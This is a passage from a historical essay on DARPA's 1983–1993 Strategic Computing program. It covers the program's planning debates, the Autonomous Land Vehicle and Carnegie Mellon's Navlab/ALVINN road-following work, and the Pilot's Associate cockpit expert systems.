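# DARPA's Strategic Computing applications: the Autonomous Land Vehicle, the Pilot's Associate and naval battle management

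## The 1983 plan and why it had three military applications

Strategic Computing was a research program that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran from 1983 to 1993. It aimed to create "machine intelligence," meaning computers that could see, follow speech, reason and plan. The program cost about $1 billion in total, much of which paid for general research on chips, computers and artificial intelligence (AI). To show what the research was good for, DARPA also started three military projects, which it called applications: a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force fighter pilots and a planning aid for naval commanders.

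President Eisenhower created the agency after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957. It pays universities and companies to develop risky ideas far enough to prove they can work, then looks for a military service or a manufacturer to take them over. In 1981 it had 147 employees and a budget of $576.2 million, according to Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and later stopped funding. Computer science had historically received about a tenth of the agency's money, according to *Strategic Computing at DARPA* (1985), by the computer scientist Mark Stefik. The new program's planned budget for 1986 alone was about a quarter of everything DARPA had spent in 1981.

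### What DARPA proposed

DARPA's *Strategic Computing*, the plan dated 28 October 1983, put the cost of the first five years at about $600 million. The planners budgeted $50 million for fiscal 1984, $95 million for 1985 and $150 million for 1986, and left the budgets for later years undecided. Of the $295 million for those three years, only $48 million, or 16 percent, would go to the applications, and $159 million would go to general research, which DARPA called the technology base. Most of the rest would go to shared equipment and services such as networks, research computers and access to chip factories. Spending on the applications was to climb in the late 1980s and peak near the end of the program.

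The planners drew the program as a stack of layers, with shared equipment at the bottom. The second layer was microelectronics, including chips made of gallium arsenide, a semiconductor that withstands radiation better than silicon. The third was new computer designs, most of them parallel machines, in which many processors work on one problem at once. These computers would run the fourth layer, which DARPA called intelligent functions: vision, speech, natural language and expert systems. The three applications formed the top layer.

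Each application was supposed to set the requirements for the technology it depended on. The vehicle had to see the road, so its builders would tell vision researchers how fast and reliable their programs had to be. Those programs would determine how fast the computers had to be, which would in turn determine what the chip designers had to deliver. DARPA called this "pull", the idea that a demanding application forces progress in the research it depends on. The vehicle would mainly drive work on vision, the pilot's assistant work on speech, and the naval system work on natural language. All three needed expert systems.

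### Kahn, Cooper and the choice of applications

The plan began without this emphasis. Robert Kahn, who had headed DARPA's computer research office since 1979, believed that microelectronics, parallel computers and AI were all ready for a large investment, and that military uses would follow if the research was good. In September 1982 he proposed a six-year program costing $648 million to $730 million. Roland and Shiman reproduce his list of possible military uses, which included photo interpretation, robotics and a pilot's assistant. Kahn expected only one or two of them to get properly under way within the six years and thought the rest could wait for a later program.

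Robert Cooper, DARPA's director from July 1981, liked the idea but did not think he could sell it in that form. He had privately tried it out on members of Congress and their aides, who were friendly but told him he would need a clear, hard-hitting proposal to get several hundred million dollars of new money. Cooper had previously directed NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, and he wanted a visible goal, a date for reaching it, and milestones, as NASA's programs had.

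The two men also disagreed about the nature of research. Kahn liked to compare the program to the Lewis and Clark expedition. The explorers could not have said beforehand what they would find, and the results of each year's research would likewise decide where to go in the next. Milestones suited the Moon landings, where engineers mostly applied known methods. Cooper answered that whoever pays for research needs a way to tell whether it is on course, and whether $600 million or $700 million is the right sum. Kahn's approach did not meet that need well, since an outsider could hardly tell a promising detour from a failure, but setting deadlines would not make unsolved problems easier to solve.

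Kahn made concessions in a second draft in May 1983. It named a pilot's assistant, a battle management system and an autonomous underwater vehicle, though only $130.5 million of its $689 million was for applications. Cooper was still dissatisfied. While Kahn was in the hospital for surgery late that summer, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a chip-design specialist newly arrived from Xerox, rewrite the plan with a small team. Kahn found the new plan "inflammatory" when he returned, but he agreed to supply the timelines Cooper wanted on condition that nobody's name appear on the document. By October a land vehicle had replaced the underwater one, and the applications, previously presented as a likely result of the research, were now meant to drive it. Clinton Kelly directed DARPA's Engineering Applications Office from November 1984 to June 1986, early in the program.

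DARPA gave eight factors for choosing an application:

- a major gain in defense, in realistic combat, by the time the services could buy the system
- an effective pull on the technology, with demands that were aggressive but feasible
- new engineering knowledge in AI software, such as planning and navigation
- a trial at realistic scale, because methods that work in a laboratory can fail when enlarged
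- a stable, accessible and visible test bed, meaning a setting in which to try experimental software
- an existing military program with equipment and experienced people to draw on
- a mix of projects that involved all three services
- a good chance of handing the technology over to the services

These factors did not settle the choice of the three applications. The planners acknowledged that an underwater vehicle might prove better than a land vehicle, and a land combat system better than the naval one. The factor about existing programs did favor the Navy, since DARPA was already trying out expert systems aboard the aircraft carrier USS *Carl Vinson*.

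Concern about Japanese computing may have done more than the applications to win the money. In 1981 the Japanese government announced its Fifth Generation program, a ten-year effort to build computers with human-like intelligence, and Congress was alarmed. Cooper and Kahn had both looked into the Japanese work and thought it well behind American research, but Cooper later admitted using the Japanese threat "unabashedly" in private talks on Capitol Hill. Roland and Shiman judge that this argument did more than any other to persuade Congress. President Reagan signed the appropriation on 8 December 1983.

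### Expert systems and the computers of 1983

An expert system is a program that reasons with if-then rules and facts collected from human specialists. A rule for a self-driving vehicle might be "if the road ahead is blocked and a side track leads toward the goal, then plan a route along the side track." Suppose the vehicle's map already holds the fact "side track leads toward goal", and its cameras add the fact "road ahead blocked" to the program's memory. The program finds that stored facts match both of the rule's conditions, so it fires the rule, which adds the new fact "route runs along side track". That fact may satisfy the conditions of another rule, perhaps one that lowers the vehicle's speed on unpaved ground, and in this way the program works from observations to actions.

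DARPA's planners valued such systems because people could change them quickly. Their example was a computer-controlled radar meant to follow every aircraft in view. In a recent conflict, opponents who owned the same radar flew toward it in groups of four and then split in four directions. The radar jittered around the middle of the group and lost all four. Programmers at home had to write and test new software and fly it out to the radar sites, which took several days. In an expert system, knowledge is stored as separate rules, so a specialist could, in principle, add one for the new tactic without rebuilding the program.

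The existing systems were small and slow. DARPA put the average at about 2,000 rules and 50 to 100 rule firings a second. One firing could take tens of thousands of machine instructions. The special computers then sold for AI work ran a little over one million instructions a second, enough for 50 to 100 firings at 10,000 to 20,000 instructions each. The most powerful conventional computers ran 30 to 40 million instructions a second.

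Vision was further behind. In one university experiment, a robot cart needed 15 minutes of computing for every meter it moved down a corridor. To keep up a walking pace, it would have needed a computer about a thousand times faster. The planners expected single-processor machines to improve by only 20 to 30 percent a year, which compounds to a factor of 6 to 14 over a decade. The rest of the improvement had to come from parallel computers and better programs. DARPA acknowledged that practical experience with parallel machines was still very limited.

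### A schedule that assumed breakthroughs

The planners nevertheless put dates on what the research would deliver.

| Function | Application pulling it | Objective for fiscal 1986 | Last objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | Land vehicle | Recognize simple terrain and crude objects | 1992: carry out reconnaissance in changing surroundings |
| Speech | Pilot's assistant and naval system | Recognize 100 words from one known speaker in severe noise | 1992: recognize sentences from any speaker, with a 10,000-word vocabulary |
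| Natural language | Naval system | Handle some commands and queries | 1993: support planning by several users and understand streams of text |

Funding for the applications was to start in fiscal 1984, two years before the first of these objectives and eight or nine years before the last. AI computers small enough for field trials would not reach contractors until 1987, so a company that began work on an application in 1984 or 1985 had to either design around components that did not exist yet or buy what was on the market. Buying was safer, but as Roland and Shiman point out, building an application from available parts is ordinary engineering and leads to very little research.

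Kahn and his colleagues knew about the problem. In a July 1983 draft, they conceded that success would depend on "technological breakthroughs", which no one can schedule. In the final version, they warned readers not to treat the timelines as a closed chart of fixed steps, like those the Navy had used to manage its Polaris missile program. They also delayed most of the spending on applications until the late 1980s. This reduced the problem, but the plan still set dates. The planners also said little about how an advance in a university laboratory would reach the contractor waiting for it.

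### Criticism and support, 1984–1985

The best-known early criticism of the plan questioned whether its computers could be trusted. Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman wrote it in 1984 for Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that grew out of an electronic discussion about nuclear war at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto. *Communications of the ACM* published it in February 1985, and Computers and People (1985) reprinted it a few months later. DARPA had promised computers that could adapt to "unanticipated enemy behavior in the field". Ornstein, Smith and Suchman replied that any computer system, with or without AI, can respond appropriately only to a limited range of situations. They also objected that DARPA was steering computer scientists toward military goals when it could have let them follow their own course.

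The rule about the side track illustrates the first objection. If the enemy has mined the track, the vehicle will drive onto the mines unless somebody has written a rule about mines. More rules would let the program handle more situations, but an enemy will look for situations the rules don't cover. DARPA argued for expert systems on the grounds that people can revise their rules quickly. This is only a partial answer, because quick revision shortens the repair after a failure but doesn't protect the first crew to meet a new tactic. In DARPA's own story, the radar would still have lost its four aircraft the first time.

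The criticism did the program little harm in Washington. Roland and Shiman think it even raised the program's standing in the Pentagon, where officers were rather pleased by talk of fighting robots.

Stefik was milder. The summary of his July 1985 article in *Communications of the ACM*, *Strategic computing at DARPA*, calls the program ambitious and "basically sound", though perhaps overscheduled and troubled by problems of definition.

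The Pentagon's outside scientific advisers had already sided with DARPA. In the Defense Science Board's *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984), a task force under the geneticist and Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg called DARPA's use of the three driving problems "absolutely right". The endorsement deserves somewhat less weight because Cooper's budget paid for the study, a DARPA program manager served as its executive secretary, and it appeared a year after Congress had approved the program.

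Its details were also less encouraging than its verdict. The members could not agree on whether autonomous vehicles would be useful in combat, or on how soon the applications they discussed could work. They contrasted a laboratory demonstration that had 100 rules and a day to respond with a life-or-death system that would need 10,000 rules and have to answer within one second. They warned that collecting the rules from human specialists might cost more than the hardware and everything else combined.

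Two members went further. Robert Everett, president of the defense research company MITRE, thought the military needed a better understanding of its problems more than it needed computer power. Frederick Brooks, who had led the software work for IBM's System/360 computers, feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that were not ready to be solved. He recommended that the services look to small but powerful microcomputers, which commercial companies were already improving without DARPA's help.

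## The Autonomous Land Vehicle and Carnegie Mellon's Navlab

The Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV) was to be a robot scout for the Army. DARPA's planners imagined a vehicle that could drive up to 50 km cross-country from one designated position to another, at speeds of up to 60 km/h. It would plan a route from a digital map, steer around obstacles the map did not show, check its position against landmarks and report any targets it found on arrival.

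The planners estimated what this would take by scaling up from laboratory experiments. Navigation would need an expert system of about 6,500 rules firing 7,000 times a second, at least 70 times the rate of existing systems. Vision would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, at least 250 times what the most powerful conventional computers of 1983 could do. The computers also had to fit into 6 to 15 cubic feet and run on less than one kilowatt.

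Clinton Kelly, who ran the project for DARPA, deliberately made the schedule hard. He asked vision researchers what they could deliver and when, and then, he told Roland and Shiman, "sort of added twenty percent". The researchers objected, and they compromised on dates that Kelly thought too easy and the researchers thought too difficult. The schedule below comes from *Developing Technologies for Army Autonomous Land Vehicles* (Leighty and Lane, 1985). Both men worked for the Army, Robert Leighty at the laboratory that administered the ALV contract.

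| Year | Task | Distance | Top speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Follow a paved road | 2 km | 10 km/h |
| 1986 | Follow a road and avoid fixed obstacles | 5 km | 20 km/h |
| 1987 | Plan and drive a route across open desert | 5 km | 5 km/h |
| 1988 | Plan and drive a route through a road network, using landmarks | 20 km | 20 km/h |
| 1989 | Cross desert with obstacles, replanning when blocked | 20 km | 10 km/h |
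| 1990 | Drive through woods, and on paved and unpaved roads | 20 km and 50 km | 50 km/h |

Other sources give different figures. The National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002), which cites the 1983 plan, puts the road speed for 1990 at 80 km/h. The contractor's engineers listed longer distances, 20 km for 1986 and 10 km for 1987.

### The run of May 1985

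The aerospace company Martin Marietta won the contract, worth $10.6 million over 42 months, in August 1984. Late that year DARPA added a demonstration for the following May, so the company had no time for experimental parts and bought nearly everything off the shelf. It put a fiberglass box 14 feet long and 10 feet high on an eight-wheeled chassis that turned like a tank, by slowing the wheels on one side. FlightGlobal later wrote that the vehicle looked "more like a Winnebago than a robot." The University of Maryland, which already had a working vision program, helped with the software.

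The task in May was to follow one kilometer of paved road at 5 km/h. Lowrie, Thomas and colleagues (1985), in *The Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV) Preliminary Road-Following Demonstration*, describe how the system worked:

1. A video camera sent red, green and blue images to an image-processing computer. The software combined them so that the road stood out, blurred the result to hide the texture of the paving, and converted it to pure black and white, with the road in white.
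2. The software traced the edges of the white area and calculated where they lay on the ground. It assumed that the first 15 to 20 feet of road were flat and that the two edges ran parallel after that.
3. From the edges it calculated a row of points down the middle of the road. These points were the scene model. Each had a confidence score, which fell if the road came out narrower than its known width. A 6 m road that appeared to be 5.4 m wide scored 90 out of 100.
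4. A second program compared the scene model with the path the vehicle was already following and discarded models that fitted badly. It drew a smooth curve through the points of the others and cut the curve into steps of 25 cm. The engineers called this the reference trajectory.
5. A third program checked the vehicle's position, heading and speed against the reference trajectory 25 times a second and corrected the steering.

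The vehicle also carried a map of the track, which engineers had surveyed to within 15 cm. When the software could not build a usable scene model from the camera images, it made a substitute from the surveyed points. The rules allowed this for up to a quarter of the distance.

The engineers needed the reference trajectory because vision programs were about a thousand times too slow to steer the vehicle directly. It always drove on slightly old information, and they calculated how old the information could be. The vehicle was 3 m wide and the road about 6 m, and they wanted to stay within 0.5 m of the center line. They estimated the error in meters at a distance *D* along the path as

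*E* = 0.3 + 0.02*D*.

The 0.3 covers steering errors. The other term covers errors in vision, navigation and camera alignment, which grow with distance. Setting *E* to 0.5 gives *D* = 10, so a path could be at most 10 m long. If the computer takes *T* seconds to turn an image into a path, the vehicle travels for *T* seconds before that path is ready, then for another *T* seconds while the computer processes the next image. The distance it covers in 2*T* seconds must therefore be less than 10 m. At 5 km/h, or 1.4 m a second, *T* must be below 3.6 seconds. The engineers set the vision software to produce a scene model every 2.4 seconds, which left some margin.

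On the day, the vehicle covered 1,016 m in 1,060 seconds, according to Roland and Shiman, an average of about 3.5 km/h. Leighty and Lane credit the run with 5 km/h, which is inconsistent with that time. The software produced 238 scene models, or one every 4.5 seconds on average. This was too slow for 5 km/h but fast enough for the vehicle's actual speed, at which the same formula allows 5.2 seconds per model.

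The vehicle did better on the rule about the map. It drove 870 m, or 86 percent of the course, using its camera images. The software used the map 18 times, mostly for less than a meter, so a few longer stretches must account for nearly all of the remaining 146 m.

DARPA claimed that the ALV had driven 100 times faster than any earlier autonomous vehicle. The comparison left out a Japanese laboratory's vehicle that, according to the National Research Council, followed roads at up to 30 km/h in 1977. The Japanese vehicle used specialized hardware to track white lines and similar features, whereas the ALV had to find the road surface itself.

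### From roads to open country

In the November 1985 demonstration, the vehicle had to drive a straight road at 10 km/h, take a sharp curve at 3 km/h, stop at a T-intersection, turn around on the spot and drive back, all without help from the map. Martin Marietta added a laser scanner, which swept a beam over the ground ahead and measured the distance to whatever reflected it. The vehicle passed, though it often behaved erratically. Leighty and Lane say it reached 5 km at 10 km/h by the end of the year, but their paper is dated October, so the figure may have been a plan. They also report that at 10 km/h the image processor was almost at its limit. It could not analyze video and laser data at the same time, so the software had to choose between them.

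Turk, Morgenthaler and two colleagues at Martin Marietta report the next year's results in *Video Road-Following for the Autonomous Land Vehicle* (1987). In June 1986 the ALV drove 4.5 km at up to 10 km/h, over a changing road surface and around a near-hairpin curve. In October it steered around obstacles and, separately, reached 20 km/h on clear road. The 1986 schedule had listed that speed and obstacle avoidance together.

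In August 1987 a team from Hughes, whose AI laboratory wrote planning software for the project, came to Denver to test the ALV off-road. The planner chose a route from a digital map and changed it as the laser scanner found obstacles. No autonomous vehicle had driven cross-country this way before. The ALV drove around gullies, bushes and rock outcrops at 3.5 to 5 km/h, compared with 10 km/h for a person driving a pickup truck over the course. Over about a year of trials, it completed roughly three-quarters of its runs, some of them several kilometers long.

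These speeds are a poor guide to how the vehicle would have performed on unknown ground. The scanner could reliably detect only objects at least two to three feet high, and the team chose routes that had nothing smaller in the way. Ditches and bushes were also major problems. A dense bush reflects the laser much as a rock does, although the vehicle could have pushed through the bush.

The last formal demonstration took place on a road in November 1987. The ALV reached 20 km/h, averaged 14 km/h, above the required 10 km/h, and drove around plastic trash cans at up to 8 km/h.

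### Why the road was hard to find

The software found the road by its color. Pavement near Denver is bluish and the dirt beside it reddish, so subtracting the blue image from the red one made the boundary clear. The program then sampled pixels assumed to be road and used their values to set the threshold between road and non-road.

Turk and colleagues report that shadows, potholes and patches of new tarmac shifted the sampled values and moved the dividing line. At first the program sampled 125 fixed places in the image, and on a curve some of them fell on dirt or grass. The engineers fixed this by predicting where the road would appear and sampling there. They also ignored the darker samples, which removed much of the trouble from shadows. Dirt on the road remained a problem because it looked bright in the combined image, as pavement did, and heavy vehicles working around the ALV kept bringing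 more of it onto the track. In the fall, low sun reflected off polished pebbles in the tarmac and caused more errors. Results changed from month to month and sometimes from one test to the next.

The shape of the road caused a second set of problems. Maryland's first method for turning road edges into ground positions worked in the laboratory, but outdoors it sometimes produced a road that folded back on itself. A pothole could cause this by making one edge jagged, so that the two edges seemed to meet in the wrong place. The next method, which treated the ground as perfectly flat, was fast but inaccurate and failed on hills. A third method handled hills but not curves, and a fourth handled both but was too slow for the vehicle's computers. Martin Marietta had hoped for one method that would work on every road, but it needed several and a way to choose among them.

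### Demonstrations against research

Martin Marietta was supposed to meet the demonstration dates and also let university researchers try out their software on the vehicle. Preparing for the demonstrations left almost no time for the researchers. In the two months before one demonstration, the company ran more than 400 tests, 60 of them over the whole track. It also had nothing to gain from running experimental software that might fail.

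The universities wrote their software for the Unix operating system, which Martin Marietta's computers did not run. The company also lacked a connection to the ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet, until at least late 1987. Researchers therefore had to travel to Denver and rewrite their programs there, with help from engineers who had little time to spare.

The timing of the contracts had made things worse. DARPA hired the ALV's builder in August 1984, but most of the vision researchers meant to supply it signed between January and August 1985, and three more groups didn't sign until 1986. Some started after the vehicle had driven its first kilometer.

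Ronald Ohlander, who managed DARPA's AI research, had expected trouble of this kind. He had paid Carnegie Mellon University to work on road following with its own small robots, partly to see "what a university could do with a lot less money". In May 1985 he backed its proposal for a larger vehicle, which became Navlab.

That summer he also drafted a plan for moving research into the applications. In each field of AI, one contractor would combine the work of all the others into a working general system, test it without demonstration deadlines, and hand over a new version about every two years. Carnegie Mellon got the job for vision. But Ohlander retired from the Navy and left DARPA before finishing the plan, and the agency never formally adopted it. Saul Amarel, who took over the computer research office in September 1985, doubted that anyone could assemble a good system from parts that separate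 groups had written for their own purposes. He encouraged Carnegie Mellon to concentrate on Navlab. The university's researchers came to agree after finding that software from elsewhere was hard to integrate and usually failed outside the laboratory where it was written.

Some research did reach the ALV. In the summer of 1986 Carnegie Mellon supplied a path planner and an obstacle detector, and a year later the vehicle received Warp, a parallel computer the university had developed under Strategic Computing. The ALV's new computers also ran Unix. These changes removed much of what had kept researchers away, but they came only months before DARPA gave up on the schedule.

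### The end of the ALV

On 6 November 1987, the day after the last demonstration, a panel of DARPA officials and researchers visited Denver. Takeo Kanade, who led vision research at Carnegie Mellon, praised Martin Marietta's efforts but called the program "too much demo-driven." He said the company spent much of its time "shopping" for existing techniques that would get it through the next demonstration. Kanade was not a neutral judge, since his university had a rival vehicle, but the company's choices support his criticism, such as its use of the flat-ground method because it was quick.

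DARPA dropped the milestones on the panel's advice and kept the ALV as a test bed for researchers. Few came, and most of those who did wanted to take home recordings from its sensors. The first phase had cost over $13 million. The test bed would cost another $3 million to $4 million a year, plus $2 million for related work. In April 1988, days after Kelly left the agency, DARPA canceled the program.

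Roland and Shiman also blame the Army, which had no requirement for robot combat vehicles and took little interest. One officer complained that the ALV was huge, slow and painted white, and would make an easy target. Leighty and Lane had reported more interest in 1985. They wrote that the Infantry School wanted a remotely driven antitank weapon, the Armor School wanted a family of robot vehicles, and the Army planned to try the ALV's software in 1986 on two test vehicles, one from FMC Corporation and one from General Dynamics. The two accounts can be reconciled, because in the near term the Army mostly wanted a vehicle that a soldier could drive from a distance, with autonomy to follow later. It had no pressing need for what DARPA was building and did not pay for it, whereas the Air Force and Navy both helped fund their applications.

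### Navlab and ALVINN

Navlab was a Chevrolet van that Carnegie Mellon had fitted with computers, a video camera and the same kind of laser scanner as the ALV. It began tests in early 1986. The university had offered to build two vans for less than $1.2 million, but budget cuts left it with one. Researchers rode inside, so they could watch a program fail, change it and try again. A person could also drive the van to a new site before switching to computer control. In early tests it moved at 10 cm a second.

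Its software consisted of separate programs that ran continuously and exchanged information through a shared store. A program that needed a scene model posted a request there and waited for another program to answer. This made it fairly easy to replace one part without changing the rest. In November 1986 the researchers showed DARPA officials a road-following system developed in Schenley Park, next to the campus. An earlier robot of theirs had sometimes misidentified tree trunks there as roads because trunks have straight edges.

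ALVINN, the most influential program to run on Navlab, replaced hand-written methods for finding the road with an artificial neural network. Such a network is made of simple connected units and learns from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections. Dean Pomerleau, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon, described the program in *ALVINN* (1988). Its 1,217 inputs were a coarse video image of 30 by 32 points, a laser range image of 8 by 32 points and one unit for the brightness of the road. These fed a middle layer of units, which fed 45 outputs for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right.

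Pomerleau trained the network on simulated road images, each paired with the correct steering direction. After each image, the training procedure compared the network's output with the correct direction and adjusted the connections to reduce the difference. The trained network then steered Navlab along real roads, but only under certain conditions. A later version was simpler, with a 30 by 32 image as its only input, five middle units and 30 outputs. The Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute said it learned by "watching a person drive."

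ALVINN avoided much of the work that had occupied Martin Marietta. The network learned which features were useful on each road, so nobody had to decide that red minus blue was a good way to find pavement, or retune the program when the season changed. According to the National Research Council, ALVINN raised speeds on roads from 20 km/h to more than 80 km/h by 1991. The first Navlab could not go that fast, so Carnegie Mellon built a successor on an Army truck. However, ALVINN only steered, and a network trained on one kind of road could not be relied on for another. In 1991 the university's researchers still thought that no single vision system would handle every road.

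A small German group had a faster vehicle than either the ALV or the Navlab. Ernst Dickmanns, at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, had a van driving itself at about 36 km/h in December 1986, two months after the ALV first reached 20 km/h, and the van later reached 100 km/h. Dickmanns made the problem easier by choosing the autobahn, where curves are gentle and the edges clear. His computers examined only a few small patches of each image, where a road edge or marking was likely to appear. The van did not look for obstacles, and shadows, puddles and dirt could confuse it as they did the ALV. It could not have made the ALV's cross-country runs. Still, its success suggests that Martin Marietta's trouble with speed came partly from processing far more of each image than road following required.

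### Did the vehicle pull research along?

Roland and Shiman conclude that the applications failed to connect with the technology base, and they criticize the ALV most: "Instead of pulling technology, the original ALV stifled it." They argue that its engineers avoided new research because they could not risk failing in public, and that the money might have done more good in the laboratories. Eric Gilliam's essay for the Good Science Project, *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, is more favorable. It treats the three as "North Star" applications, and on that view the ALV was valuable because it pulled research forward.

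Both views fit part of the evidence. The program's ambitious goal seems to have helped the research, but its tight demonstration schedule seems to have harmed it. Vision researchers who had worked on isolated laboratory problems spent several years trying to make a vehicle drive outdoors, and they probably would not have done so on that scale without the ALV program. The off-road runs also showed that planning and sensing had to work closely together, a lesson that designers of later robot vehicles used. But the demonstrations did very little to advance the technology. The best results on roads came from Navlab, which had no public deadlines, and from neural networks, which Strategic Computing had discounted.

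In 1995 Pomerleau and a colleague crossed the United States in a later Navlab. They worked the pedals, and the vehicle steered itself for about 98 percent of the way. Ten years later, five vehicles with nobody aboard finished DARPA's Grand Challenge, a 132-mile race through the Mojave Desert. Fortune reported that by November 2026 driverless cars from the American company Waymo were giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

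## The Pilot's Associate

The Pilot's Associate was an electronic assistant for fighter pilots. Unlike the ALV, it left a person in control. Its software was meant to monitor the aircraft and the battle, make plans and offer advice. DARPA's planners wrote in 1983 that incoming data and communications regularly overwhelmed pilots in combat. The many switches, buttons and knobs on the controls added to the load. Each piece of equipment was there for a good reason, but engineers had become much better at adding equipment than at helping one person use it all.

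In its simplest form, the Associate would take over routine chores and carry out some actions the pilot had approved in advance. A more advanced version would do things no pilot could, such as detecting the faint early signs of a malfunction. Each pilot would train a personal copy, and might instruct it to change the sensitivity of the controls if enemy fire damaged a wing. The copies would also share some of what they had learned, and experienced pilots would contribute tactics for newcomers to use on their first day of combat.

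### The targets for rules, speed and speech

The planners expected that monitoring the engines, electrical supply and hydraulics alone might take several thousand rules, more than the average expert system of 1983 had in total. The Associate would also need knowledge of the mission, tactics, geography, navigation aids, friendly forces, and enemy aircraft and defenses. It would have to process its rules perhaps 100 times faster than existing systems, at 5,000 to 10,000 rule firings a second. The computers would eventually have to be small and rugged enough for a fighter.

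DARPA wanted the Pilot's Associate to accept spoken commands because the pilot's hands were busy. Recognizing speech in a cockpit was difficult, since noise could reach 115 decibels and the helmet, face mask, hard turns and stress of combat all changed the pilot's voice. The planners considered template matching, among other techniques, in which a computer compares each incoming sound with stored patterns of words. A pattern recorded on the ground may be a poor match for the same word spoken through a mask in a tight turn. The planners estimated that the first cockpit demonstration of speech recognition would need 40 million instructions a second, as many as the most powerful conventional computers of 1983 could run. By 1989 they wanted a system that could recognize connected speech from any pilot in severe noise, using 200 words and a strict grammar.

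Texas Instruments had a 200-word system for connected speech by 1987, and pilots tested it in F-16 fighters, according to Roland and Shiman. This seems to have been two years ahead of schedule, but vocabulary size was probably the easier part of the target. Roland and Shiman also report that in early 1990 DARPA's speech program still could not recognize speech in noisy, stressful surroundings. This mattered less because the Associate needed only a small vocabulary. The Good Science Project says it needed about fifty short commands, such as "Fire!", and considers computing power the more serious risk.

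### The Air Force and its contractors

The 1983 plan described the Associate only vaguely, so DARPA hired Perceptronics and other companies to work out what it should consist of. Scientists and engineers at the Air Force's Wright Aeronautical Laboratories, near Dayton, Ohio, then did most of the planning. They wrote a contract without detailed specifications, which one of them remembered as an "almost philosophical document". It let the Air Force pay for research toward a general goal and settle the details along the way. A board of AI researchers and a group of experienced flight crews and engineers advised the program.

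In February 1986 two teams won contracts. Lockheed-Georgia led a team of eight companies and universities and received $13.2 million to work on air-to-air missions. McDonnell Aircraft led a team of three companies and received $8.8 million for air-to-ground missions. Each of the two lead companies paid half the cost of its team's work because it hoped the work would help it win the contract for the Air Force's next fighter, the Advanced Tactical Fighter.

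Boeing ran a smaller project for the same two sponsors. *Pilot's Associate Demonstration One* (Pohlmann and Payne, 1988) describes four prototype expert systems that Boeing connected to an engineering flight simulator. The main one used the output of the other three to manage the information presented to the crew.

### Five expert systems and a stuck fuel valve

*Pilot's Associate* (Banks and Lizza, 1991) describes a design with five expert systems. Two assessed the situation, two made plans, and the fifth communicated with the pilot. Captain Sheila Banks was the Air Force's chief engineer on the project, and Major Carl Lizza was its program manager.

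In Lockheed's first major demonstration, the software had to deal with a stuck fuel valve. The following simplified example shows how such a fault would involve all five systems:

1. **System status** monitored the aircraft. It notices that fuel has stopped flowing from one tank although the valve should be open, concludes that the valve has stuck, and subtracts the trapped fuel from the total.
2. **Situation assessment** monitored the world outside. It reports that two enemy aircraft are near the planned route.
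3. **The mission planner** kept the overall plan up to date. It calculates that the remaining fuel will not cover the original route and proposes a shorter one.
4. **The tactics planner** handled immediate threats. It finds that the shorter route passes within range of the enemy aircraft and recommends a detour at high speed, which would burn more fuel.
5. **The pilot-vehicle interface** decides what to tell the pilot, and when. A warning about fuel for the trip home can wait a few seconds if a missile is on its way.

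When Lockheed's engineers combined the expert systems in the Pilot's Associate, the systems sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice. The mission planner's advice was meant to save fuel, while the tactics planner's was meant to keep the aircraft from being shot at. Each was sensible for its own purpose. Better rules inside each system would not have solved the problem, because the right choice depended on what the pilot was trying to do.

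### The plan and goal graph

The software could have asked the pilot, but Lockheed did not want it to ask questions in the middle of a dogfight. Its engineers instead had the software infer the pilot's intention from his actions. They used what they called a plan and goal graph, a network that linked the actions a pilot might take to the plans they could belong to, and those plans to the goals of the mission. A tiny piece of such a graph might look like this:

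- Goal: keep the aircraft safe
  - Plan: dodge a missile (turn hard, release flares)
  - Plan: leave the fight (turn away, accelerate, head for base)
- Goal: destroy the enemy aircraft
  - Plan: attack from the side (turn hard, select a weapon)

Suppose the pilot turns hard. Two plans include a hard turn, so the software cannot yet identify which one he is following. If he then releases flares, only the plan for evading a missile fits both actions, and the software can trace that plan up to the goal of keeping the aircraft safe. It can use this to choose between its expert systems, and so put the tactics planner's advice first, show the missile's position and hold back the new route. If the pilot selects a weapon instead, the turn suggests an attack, and he needs information about the target.

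The graph was a new idea that came out of the project, but it could only recognize plans that somebody had put into it. If a pilot improvised, his actions might match no plan, or they might match the wrong one and he would receive help with something he was not doing.

### The demonstrations

Lockheed held its first major demonstration in March 1988, in a simulated cockpit. Besides finding the stuck valve, the software drew up a new mission plan when the situation changed, advised the pilot on evasive action and released flares. According to the Good Science Project, the computers took 180 minutes to process 30 minutes of flight, so the system ran at one-sixth of the speed needed to advise a pilot in flight.

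The Good Science Project does not count this as a delay. Lockheed had not used the fastest machines available, and the program's planners expected to move the software to parallel computers around 1990. DARPA was also paying for smaller machines. LISP was the main programming language of AI research, and in 1983 DARPA had approved $6 million for Texas Instruments to put a LISP processor on a single chip if the company spent another $6 million on software.

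The demonstration showed that the separate expert systems could handle a series of realistic events together. The Associate ran six times too slowly for pilots to fly a normal mission with it, so the demonstration could not test whether it would help them fight better. The Air Force was still pleased, and hoped to have a version ready for aircraft within three years.

In a second demonstration in November 1989, the software worked with less perfect sensor data. Lockheed had also rewritten some of the programs in faster languages and moved some of the expert systems to faster computers. The Air Force then began a phase meant to make the system cope with the pace and uncertainties of a real battle. By 1991, Lockheed's tests included simulated combat, trials with people at the controls and measurements of real-time performance (Geddes, 1991). The 1983 plan had called for trials in research aircraft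 after the simulator tests, but the Associate never reached that stage.

### Why it did not enter service

The Good Science Project dates the failure of the Pilot's Associate to about 1991, when it became clear that important functions would not work well enough under realistic conditions. It quotes Banks and Lizza's explanation that the program "often needed nonexistent technology to implement the design." They said that too little research had been done on reasoning under uncertainty, modeling the pilot and software development tools, and that methods for checking such software were missing.

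Uncertainty was a problem because an expert system builds one conclusion on another. Suppose the software identifies a radar contact, classifies it as hostile, infers its target, predicts its next move and picks a response. If each step has a 90 percent chance of being right when the earlier steps are right, the chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. The designers needed sound ways to estimate these probabilities from conflicting sensor data, and to decide when a conclusion was certain enough to justify interrupting the pilot.

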